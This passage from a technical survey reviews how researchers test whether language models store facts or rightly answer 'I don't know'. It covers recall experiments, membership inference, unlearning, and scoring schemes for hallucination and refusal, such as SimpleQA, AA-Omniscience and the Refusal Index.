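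At the other extreme, the tester can name a subject and ask the model for every fact it can give about it. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) did this with 20 models and checked the answers against facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model mentioned more than 35% of the reference facts. The sources supported 82.7% of the statements in GPT-5 Nano's brief answers, but those answers covered only 8.9% of the reference facts.

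The models may still have stored the other facts, because a list of a few dozen has to leave many out. Open-ended questions can reveal knowledge that no tester thought to ask about, but a model's failure to mention a fact is even weaker evidence that it never stored the fact than a wrong answer to a direct question is.

### Whether "I don't know" tracks absence

A model might say "I don't know" only for facts it hasn't stored, or also for facts it can't recall, or for almost anything difficult. WikiProfile can't be used to distinguish these cases, because its grades ignore answers in which the model makes no attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly twice, incorrectly once, and says "I don't know" the other five times. Its grade on that question is 2/3, which is a pass. If it declines all eight times, the question has no grade. WikiProfile excludes a fact if this happens with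 both wordings of a direct or reverse question, or with both questions that supply context.

This makes little difference to the profiles. Partly correct and unattempted answers together were rare, and Calderon and colleagues got similar results when they treated them in other ways. These answers were rare partly because the models were told only to give a concise answer, so the test provides little evidence of how models behave when they are free to decline.

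Wrongful denials also complicate grading. When asked where the fossil "Apex" went on loan in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the loan had taken place in 2022, so it couldn't answer. The main grader marked this as incorrect, but a second grader, based on GPT-5, marked it as no attempt, which would have excluded a false statement about the loan from the calculation.

Kim and colleagues come closest to comparing "I don't know" responses with recoverability. They sorted the questions a model got wrong into three groups, first using instructions that asked only for an answer and then adding one that invited "I don't know".

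| Result across all wordings and settings | Answer-only instructions | With the invitation added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never correct, with doubt expressed at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never correct, and never any doubt | 36% | 4% |

The table doesn't show whether the models declined inaccessible facts more often than accessible ones. When invited to say "I don't know", they expressed doubt at least once about nearly every question they never got right. But a question goes into the top row after one correct answer, however often the model declined it under the new instruction. A model that said "I don't know" to every question whenever it was allowed to would produce almost the same table, because under the answer-only instructions it would still give the facts it could recall.

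*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measures how often a model abstains when it doesn't give the right answer. All six Jais 3 models usually abstained in such cases when they used a lot of thinking. But the measure doesn't distinguish facts a model never learned from stored facts it can't recall.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated questions that models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The models chose the right answer about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If each answer came either from knowledge or from a coin toss, the models knew about 32% of the answers. Many of the abstentions were therefore probably reasonable, but in a substantial minority the models had knowledge they could have used. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6%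 of these cases to the question being unanswerable, although "I don't know" would have been a better explanation because it doesn't imply that the question has no answer.

A direct test would ask models WikiProfile's questions, allow them to decline, and count the refusals separately for each profile. If a model declined much more often on facts it doesn't encode than on facts it encodes but can't recall, its "I don't know" would be evidence that it hasn't stored the fact. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

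### When more effort would bring out the answer

A model that answers without thinking may say "I don't know" about something it could have recalled by thinking. WikiProfile gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. GPT-5 doesn't know 38.5% of the facts without thinking, and thinking lets it recall 58% of those, compared with only 14% for Gemma 3 27B. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, since thinking also makes a model lose some facts that it knew directly. Even so, if GPT-5 said "I don't know" about a Wikipedia fact without thinking, the answer would be premature more often than not, whereas thinking would seldom help Gemma.

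Whether the quick answer is appropriate depends on what the user needs and what the model claims. Someone who wants an immediate reply may prefer "I can't recall that offhand" to a long wait. That reply is honest, and the user can learn from it that another attempt might work. If the user has asked for careful research, the model should try again before refusing.

The model could always reason for longer, but this takes more time and computation and gives it more chances to generate false supporting facts. Ideally, the model would first estimate whether more reasoning is likely to help it recall the answer. Calderon and colleagues treat this as a problem of metacognition, in which the model has to detect that direct recall isn't enough.

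If thinking produces a candidate answer but the model remains unsure, Yona and colleagues recommend that it give the answer and express its doubt. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A reply such as "It may have been Love and Money, but I'm not sure" keeps an answer that a strict refusal would discard. The doubt has to reflect the model's actual uncertainty about that answer, because the same warning on every answer doesn't help the user decide what to check.

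The correct response to a question can therefore change with how much thinking the tester allows. If a model declines at a low thinking setting and answers correctly at a high one, a grader should record the earlier "I don't know" as a recall failure at the low setting. It counts as over-refusal only if the model would have answered correctly without the extra thinking.

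## Checking answers against known training data

WikiProfile uses only a model's answers to infer what the model has stored, so it can't show that the model never had a chance to learn a fact. Testers can show this if they know what was in the training data. To know this, researchers have trained models on text they chose themselves and searched the data of the few models whose developers publish it. For other models, they use the probabilities a model gives a text to try to infer whether it trained on that text. They have also tried to remove facts that a model has already learned.

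### Sentences a model has seen once

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, gave 19 language models a memory test based on a 1967 experiment with people. Orhan collected 6,007 sentences from blog posts too recent for any of the models to have trained on. In each run, a model trained on 600 randomly chosen sentences, one to three times each. Another 600 sentences that the model had not studied served as foils in the test.

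In the recognition test, the model doesn't answer a question. Orhan instead measured how well it predicted each sentence, using its loss. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss means that the text was easy to predict. The model passed a trial if its loss was lower on the studied sentence than on the foil, so guessing would give 50%. After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very high, and after two or three they were nearly perfect. Orhan estimates that even the small ones beat the people in the 1967 experiment.

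Scores also stayed high when the foil was the studied sentence with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, made similar substitutions in sentences from classic novels and found that models preferred the original in at least 92% of pairs. The margin was much the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so it mostly reflected the novelist's better choice of word. Orhan's main test avoids this problem because the sentences the model studied were selected at random.

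Recall took more training. Orhan gave each model the first half of a sentence and scored that half and the model's completion together against the full sentence, so a useless completion scored about 0.5 and a perfect one scored 1. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure. The best models scored very high after two, and most were nearly perfect after three.

Orhan tested retention by training a 6-billion-parameter model on the study sentences three times and then on news articles. Recall fell steeply within about ten weight updates and slowly after that. After 100,000 updates, the model could still complete some sentences almost perfectly. Recognition declined much less. With sequences of random words, recall dropped to chance after about ten updates, but the model still predicted the sequences it had been trained on better than new ones.

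A text can therefore leave a trace in the weights that is too weak for the model to reproduce the text. The model can't easily use such a trace to recognize something it has seen before, because an ordinary question doesn't come with a foil for comparison. Orhan also searched for the training settings that gave the best memory, so the results show what a model can retain from one exposure more than what it usually retains.

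### Invented people

A model can recognize a sentence without knowing the fact it states. To study factual knowledge, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li created biographies of 100,000 invented people for *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They chose most of each person's details at random, so a model could learn those details only from the biographies.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 such people. Each biography gave six details, such as birthplace and employer, and each detail had 25 possible wordings. The researchers held back some of each person's wordings for testing, so a model could do well only by learning the facts rather than the sentences.

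They compared the model's loss on these details with a no-knowledge baseline. This is the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each birthplace is but knows nothing about any individual:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of people with the value $v$. The model first learned the overall shares, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then plateaued, for longer when there were more people to learn about. The model began to learn who was born where only after this plateau.

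The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Its loss on them rose above the baseline at about the time it began to learn about the people in its training data, which means it was confidently predicting wrong details. A model that treated the new people as unfamiliar would have used the overall shares and stayed at the baseline. If there are 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, a model that gives each of them 1% has a loss of about 4.6. A model that gives one city 90% and splits the rest among the other 99 will usually have picked the wrong city, and its average loss will be about 6.8.

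Even so, the model was less confident about people it hadn't seen in training than about people it had. It had some of the information it needed for a negative answer, but no biography contained "I don't know", so it had no example of how to use that information. The gap in confidence hardly changed when the researchers gradually added people during training. They suspect the gap would shrink if more names had to fit in a memory of fixed size, because the names would be harder to tell apart.

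Training on a fact did not guarantee that the model learned it. In one version of the experiment, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people. The model learned the celebrities' details but got only about half of the other people's details right, although it had trained on all of them. When the researchers continued training on new people, the model also quickly lost much of what it had learned about the old ones. These models are tiny and their texts are formulaic, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. The design's advantage is that the tester knows for certain which people were in the training data.

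### Counting mentions in published data

A few developers publish the training data of full-sized models. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one such family, OLMo 2. The researchers counted exact matches in the training data for names from reference databases, then selected the most common names and an equal number that appeared only once. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about these names from passages in the training data. For comparison, the researchers added questions about events after March 25, 2025, which the OLMo 2 models could not have learned about. The table shows how often each size of model chose the right answer.

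| Subject of the question | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| Names that appear once | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Later events (two sets of questions) | 33–34% | 36–38% | 44% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The models did much better on names that appeared once in their training data, so a single mention may be enough for a model to store a fact. But they also beat 25% on the later events, even though the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. The models must have found some of the right options by ruling out implausible ones. They could have done the same with the rare names, so part of their 54% to 68% score on those names is probably guesswork.

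Ye and colleagues also conclude that the smallest model stores many rare facts that it fails to express. They cite a probe that scored 84% on the rare names, compared with 54% for the model's own answers. But the probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct, so its score shows that the model's internal state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model could do this without having stored the right answers to the questions it gets wrong.

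Exact counts also tend to be too low. Nik Khah counted sentences from novels in the training data of OLMo 2 and another open model family, Pythia. Nik Khah notes that a curly quotation mark or different punctuation is enough to make a search miss a copy. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing, even when the data contain many copies of the book. The OLMo 2 index leaves out data from the last stage of pretraining. A broken search tool can also produce a false zero, so Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the data.

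Exact searches also miss paraphrases, as PhantomBench's filter does, so facts are harder to count than sentences. For example, a page might say that the Gallagher brothers' group made its debut at a Manchester club, without naming "Oasis" or "the Boardwalk". A search for pages containing both names would miss it, but would find a list of the club's past performers that says nothing about first gigs. Finding no matches is therefore evidence against exposure, but not proof. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented language rules and found only one of 19 strings from the test in any of eight large training corpora, but it acknowledges that such checks cannot prove a lack of exposure.

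### Inferring exposure from probabilities

When developers keep their training data secret, testers have to fall back on membership inference. The simplest version calculates the loss $L(x)$ and classifies the text as a training text if the loss is low enough. However, a text can have a low loss because it is repetitive or full of common phrases. A method called Zlib, after a file-compression program, corrects for this:

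$$S(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the size of the text after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so $Z(x)$ is small and the score is higher than the loss alone would suggest. A low score means the model predicts the text better than expected from its complexity, perhaps because the text was in its training data.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2. They took unseen texts from the same sources as the training texts and discarded any that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. They then matched the unseen and training texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words in the texts scored an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

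On this test Zlib, one of the oldest methods, averaged 0.68. The 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Much of the success came from purpose-made mathematics problems, on which the better methods averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. On the web pages, papers and code from the first stage of training, even Zlib reached only 0.59.

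Many earlier tests gave higher scores because their unseen texts came from a later period. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. The later articles mention new people and events, so a method can separate the two groups without detecting what the model remembers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which have no access to the model, can do far better than published methods on the same benchmarks. They instead take a saved copy of a model from partway through training and compare the texts it had already seen with those it saw next.

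The confound can also hide a real signal. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, scores changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the score for plain loss rose by 0.29 while the score for Zlib fell by 0.31.

Nik Khah found that loss did not reveal exposure more reliably as the number of copies of a sentence rose from 1 to 999. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the AUROC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. Memory should make the AUROC rise with more copies, but it fell, though the differences are within the margin of error. The AUROC was 0.83 for 12 famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but famous lines may be easy to predict for other reasons. It also depended on the unseen text used for comparison, rising to 0.94 for the same famous lines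 when Nik Khah replaced their edited versions with newly written modern sentences.

A second comparison removes differences between sentences. Nik Khah gave each sentence to both an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, whose training data contained different numbers of copies of it. If exposure mattered, the model trained on more copies should have had the lower loss. It did, but the effect was slight. Across 747 sentences, compared within each novel, the correlation between exposure and loss was about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relationship.

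These results seem to contradict Orhan's, especially since both studies measure how often a model predicts a text it was trained on better than one it wasn't. Differences in training probably explain this. Orhan tested models soon after training them on a few hundred sentences, with settings chosen to improve retention. During pretraining, a model may see a sentence once and then train on trillions of other tokens. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes the weak signal to larger models training on more data and repeating it less. Some researchers therefore combine the evidence from many texts. This may show that a developer used a particular dataset, but not that the model was trained on text about one obscure band or village.

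Membership inference is therefore least useful for unfamiliar queries, although a test of negative answers needs it most for these. Few texts mention the subjects of such queries, and with so few mentions, the model's loss is almost no guide to whether it saw them in training.

### Removing facts from a model

Researchers can also remove facts from the training data, so that the model should not know them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in their training data. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as "PERSON184". In one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, the model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7% of simple factual questions correctly without supporting text,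 and the other answered 3.9% correctly.

This drop doesn't prove that the second model's weights lack the facts. The researchers also replaced the names in the questions, so a question might ask where PERSON184 was born, which is impossible to answer. The program also missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the names in the training text. The effect on abstention is more informative. When the models had to answer from retrieved documents, the one trained without names abstained more often (20% of the time instead of 13% on a fact-checking test) and still scored higher. It seems to have relied more on the documents, perhaps because it had few memorized facts to use instead.

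Unlearning is meant to remove some of the facts a model has already learned without damaging the rest. *K-Bench* (2026) describes several approaches. Some adjust the weights to make the chosen texts less probable. Others train the model to answer questions about them with "I don't know". A third group leaves the weights alone and changes the model's input, activations or output, which may hide the facts without removing them. Researchers therefore test whether they can recover the facts.

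*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) requires that researchers change only the prompt in these tests. Further training can also restore lost facts, but it produces a different model, which may have learned them again. The paper identifies the words in each question that the original model relied on to answer correctly, and emphasizes them when questioning the unlearned model. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as randomly sampling answers did. The recovered facts must still have been in the weights, unless the new prompts gave away the answers or made them easier to guess.

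*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) instead used steering to try to recover answers a model had been trained to forget. The study compared the model's activations before and after unlearning, and used the difference to push the unlearned model back towards its earlier state. It calculated this difference from a separate set of facts, so the difference was unlikely to contain the missing answers. Steering still recovered some of the forgotten information, including in languages other than English, although the difference had been calculated using English. The result held for three unlearning methods. These methods had apparently taught the model a general tendency to withhold answers, as well as or instead of erasing individual facts.

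A model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often also reconstruct it from related facts, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. If a model has lost the name of someone's grandmother but still knows the person's mother and the mother's mother, it can work out the answer. The original fact may be gone in that case, so a recovered answer isn't always evidence of suppression. Wang, Niu and colleagues get deeper forgetting by also removing some of the supporting facts.

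In any recall test, failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone from the model. It is safer to compare the model with one trained from scratch without the relevant texts, but training a large model this way is extremely expensive, and someone still has to find every text that states the fact.

### Asking a model what it was trained on

It would be much simpler to ask a model whether it has seen a text. Shi and colleagues included two methods that come close to this. One is a quiz in which the model tries to pick out the original text from among four paraphrases. Consistently picking the original should indicate that the model has memorized the wording. The quiz's average AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

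The other method asks the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text was in its training data. The researchers first used labelled examples to optimize the prompt, which gave the model more help than an ordinary user would. The method scored 0.55 on the kinds of text used to optimize the prompt and 0.49 on other kinds. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better. But even the best methods with access to the probabilities performed poorly on the same texts, so a model may have little information on which to base its answer.

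Ye and colleagues tested a related ability by asking OLMo 2 models whether their own answers were correct. The largest model's judgments were right 84% of the time on academic questions from its training data, and 53% to 55% of the time on later events. Step-by-step reasoning didn't change its accuracy on the academic questions and lowered its accuracy on later events to 49% or 50%. Ye and colleagues interpret this as self-knowledge that works for material the model was trained on and fails for other material.

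The figures don't support the first half of that claim. The model had answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so it could have scored 83% by calling every answer right. On the later events, it could have scored 56% by calling every answer wrong. The smallest model's judgments were right only 28% of the time on the academic questions but 61% to 66% of the time on the later events, about what it would get by calling nearly all its answers wrong. A fair test would have to measure separately how often the model rejects its right answers and its wrong ones.

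A model's statement that it doesn't recognize a name may still be somewhat informative, because the probes of Bielik and Gemma showed that a model can have a strong familiarity signal for a well-known person without remembering any particular text. A model's statement that an article was not in its training data currently provides almost no information.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can prove | Which models | Cost |
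|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chosen text | Whether the model has met a text, and how much of it the model retained | Mostly small models, or existing models with extra training | A training run for each experiment |
| Counting matches in published data | That the data contain a text or name; a zero makes exposure less likely but can't rule it out | The few models with open data, such as OLMo 2 and Pythia | A free search that takes about 30 milliseconds, once an index exists |
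| Membership inference | Very little about a single ordinary text | Models that reveal their token probabilities | Seconds of computing for a batch of sentences |
| Replacing names before training | What a model does when it has had little chance to link facts to names | New models, so far up to 3 billion parameters | Preparing the data and training a pair of models from scratch |
| Unlearning, followed by recovery tests | That the model still held a fact, if the fact returns without new training, clues or inference; a failure to recover it proves nothing | Mostly models with open weights | Usually some further training, then repeated attempts at recovery |
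| Asking the model | Nothing reliable yet about a particular text | Any model | One prompt for each text |

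## Scoring negative answers

A test made only of unanswerable questions gives full marks to a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. If testers add real questions that the model can answer, they get a refusal rate for each kind of question, but a model can improve one rate and worsen the other just by refusing more or less often. To compare models, testers need to measure how well each model distinguishes the two kinds of question, separately from how readily it refuses in general.

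### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory makes this separation. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly to study how radar operators decided whether a faint trace was an aircraft or noise. Memory researchers later applied it to tests with foils. Here, the theory assumes that each item produces some level of unfamiliarity in the model, and that the model rejects the item if that level exceeds a cutoff. Rejecting an invented item is called a correct rejection, and rejecting a real item that the model knows is called a wrongful rejection.

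If the levels for invented and real items follow bell curves of equal width, the two rejection rates reveal how far apart the curves are. This distance, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity $d'$:

$$d' = z(p_{\text{invented}}) - z(p_{\text{real}})$$

Here $p_{\text{invented}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ are the shares of invented and real items that the model rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$. The same two rates give the response bias:

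$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(p_{\text{invented}}) + z(p_{\text{real}})\right]$$

The bias is zero for a model that favors neither accepting nor rejecting items, and negative for one that favors rejecting them. Suppose two models each judge 100 invented items and 100 real ones.

| | Invented items rejected | Real items rejected | $d'$ | Bias | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 180 |
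| Model B | 99% | 60% | 2.07 | −1.29 | 139 |

Model B scores higher on the invented items alone, but only because its cutoff is lower. If model A lowered its cutoff until it also rejected 99% of the invented items, it would reject about 41% of the real ones, compared with B's 60%. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC would be 0.965 for A and 0.929 for B.

In the HalluLens tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined most questions of both kinds, but its $d'$ is only 0.16. GPT-4o's $d'$ is 1.3 on the mixed names and 2.6 on the generated ones. These values are rough because the two halves of the test asked different kinds of question, and Llama may not have known the answers to many of the Wikipedia questions.

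The formula also fails for rates of 0 or 1, where $z$ is infinite. In Know2Guess, Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question and 36% of the answerable ones. A common correction counts a perfect score as half a mistake, which would give this model a $d'$ of about 3.2, slightly above the 3.0 of Qwen3.5-9B. But if its true rate on unanswerable questions were 98.6%, which is possible even with a perfect score on some 200 questions, its $d'$ would be about 2.6, below that of Qwen3.5-9B. To rank the best models, a test needs some invented items hard enough to fool them.

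Sensitivity measures only the decision to answer. A model that names the wrong band for the Boardwalk gets the same credit as one that correctly names Oasis, because neither model rejected a real item. Scores for factual questions therefore need at least three categories: right, wrong and declined.

### Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined

This sorting usually follows SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that two people verified independently. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

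*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for a grader of this type. A reply is correct if it contains all the essential information and doesn't contradict the reference answer, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it lacks the essential information but contradicts nothing. Hedging doesn't change a grade of correct or incorrect. However, any reply with a word such as "UNKNOWN" or "UNANSWERED" counts as not attempted, whatever else it contains. The table applies these rules to possible replies about the Boardwalk, where the reference answer is "Oasis".

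| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "It was probably Oasis, but I'm not sure." | correct |
| "It was probably Blur, but I'm not sure." | incorrect |
| "I don't know, but I'd guess Oasis." | correct, read literally |
| "UNKNOWN, but I'd guess Oasis." | not attempted |
| "It was either Oasis or Blur." | unclear |
| "I don't know, but the club opened in 1890." | not attempted |
| "No famous band started there." | incorrect or not attempted, depending on the grader |

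The third and fourth replies give the user the same information but get different grades. The sixth gets the same grade as a plain "I don't know", although it includes a made-up date. Jung and Gonen found false details like this in 11 of the 64 PhantomBench abstentions they read. The last reply is a wrongful denial. WikiProfile's two graders disagreed about a reply of this kind, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the date of a fossil's loan.

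Even rare grading errors can distort the results of a good model. Suppose a judge mistakes 3% of abstentions for invented answers and never makes the opposite mistake. A model that invents answers to 50% of unanswerable questions will appear to do so 51.5% of the time, which hardly matters. But a model with a true rate of 4% will appear to have one of 6.9%, so nearly half of its apparent hallucinations will be the judge's errors. A judge that agrees well with people on a mixed sample of replies may still be too unreliable to rank models that rarely hallucinate.

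A judge may also favour models from its own family. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a panel of judges from three developers in one of its benchmarks of office work. Its test of factual knowledge uses a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. There is little room for favouritism when a judge compares a name with a reference answer, but more when it decides whether a hedged reply counts as an attempt.

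### When a guess pays

After sorting the replies, the tester combines the counts. Let $c$ be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and $r$ the share that it declines. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts is then $c/(1-r)$. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of this figure and $c$, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2-r}$$

A model that declines everything scores zero, as it should. The F-score also improves when a model declines a question it would have got wrong, because this raises $r$ without lowering $c$. But the F-score can also reward guesses that are probably wrong. Answering one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is greater than $F/2$. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 had an F-score of 0.35, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. For a nearly perfect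 model, the threshold would be just under 50%.

Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer gives the tester control over this threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess pays only when its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. With a penalty of nine points, which might suit questions about drug doses, it is 90%. No single penalty suits every use, so a ranking based on one penalty depends on a judgment about how harmful errors are. If developers train their models to score well on the test, the choice of penalty can also affect how the models behave outside it.

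### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis chose a penalty of one point for AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Its grader can also mark an answer as partial. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, runs from −100 to 100:

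$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The company publishes a separate hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would receive the full 5% for this measure in the company's overall index of AI capability, but none of the 10% for accuracy.

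Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as it stood at the start of November 2026. The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published on November 17, 2026. Effort is the setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate, version 1.1 |
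|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Command A+ | no setting listed | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | about 69% (calculated) |

The last figure follows from the model's accuracy of 68% and its net score of 46. The difference means that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about 69% of the 32% it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the page and the third-highest net score. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy works out at only about 59%, but it had the highest net score, 54, because it got fewer than 5% of all questions wrong.

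When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. A year later, Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates. Easier questions don't explain the top score's later rise to 54, because version 1.1 dropped questions that most models already answered correctly, and most models score lower on that version.

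Removing easy questions has little direct effect on a rate that ignores correct answers, but the new version also has new and revised questions, so scores from the two versions are still not comparable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at max effort on the older version, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is from the new version, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's models got worse.

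The fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI may have improved the model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know, or only made it more willing to decline. Greater caution alone would normally have lowered its accuracy, which instead rose modestly. But the model could also have learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it now withheld, and the hallucination rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

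Secondary reports of these figures conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate for Carbon that is less than half the one on Artificial Analysis's own page. The 4.2% may be the rate for Gemini 4 Argon, which rounds to 4%. Carbon also got about 4.5% of all questions wrong, so the 4.2% could be a correct figure with a different denominator. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower.

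### How the denominator changes a ranking

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how heavily the scoring penalizes wrong answers. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly and declined 6%, which leaves 60% wrong. Flash-Lite answered 8% correctly, declined 41% and got 51% wrong.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
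|---|---|---|
| all questions | 60% | 51% |
| questions the model attempted | 64% | 86% |
| questions the model did not get right | 91% | 55% |

An answer from GPT-4.1 is less likely to mislead a user than one from Flash-Lite. But when GPT-4.1 doesn't know something, it is much more likely than Flash-Lite to make up an answer. Which model hallucinates more therefore depends on which of these two rates the tester measures.

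The bottom row, which uses AA-Omniscience's definition, comes closest to measuring how a model handles unfamiliar queries. But each model is scored on a different set of questions, about 960 of the 3,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 1,240 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The more a model knows, the harder or more obscure its remaining questions probably are. The set also excludes lucky guesses. If a model guessed on 400 questions and got 100 right, the rate would count only the 300 misses, and the 100 correct guesses would look like knowledge.

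These choices matter less on a benchmark of invented terms because no answer can be right. The top and bottom rows of such a table would be identical.

### Asking the refused questions again

All of the scores so far leave out what a model would have said if it hadn't declined, so they don't distinguish appropriate refusals from over-refusals. Pan and colleagues first let the model answer or decline each question. They then repeat the questions it declined, telling it to always give an answer. Suppose this produced the following counts for 1,000 questions.

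| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Declined in the first pass | 300 | 100 |
| Answered in the first pass | 240 | 360 |

The 100 questions in the top right are over-refusals. The model declined 56% of the 540 questions it gets wrong and 22% of the 460 it gets right. If it had declined 400 questions at random, about 216 would have been ones it gets wrong. The actual number was 300, so the model has some ability to identify the questions it gets wrong.

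Pan and colleagues measure that awareness with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A score of 1 means that the harder a question is for the model, the more likely the model is to decline it. A score of 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

Two passes don't reveal these probabilities, since each question only produces a yes or no for refusal and another for error. The method therefore assumes that each question has a hidden tendency to be declined, $Z_R$, and a hidden difficulty, $Z_W$, which together follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The model declines when $Z_R$ exceeds a cutoff and is wrong when $Z_W$ exceeds another. In the example, 40% of questions must lie above the first cutoff and 54% above the second, which puts the cutoffs at 0.253 and −0.100.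 The remaining step is to find the correlation that puts 30% of questions above both:

$$P(Z_R > 0.253,\; Z_W > -0.100) = 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \approx 0.53$$

A standard formula converts this into a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right) \approx 0.51$$

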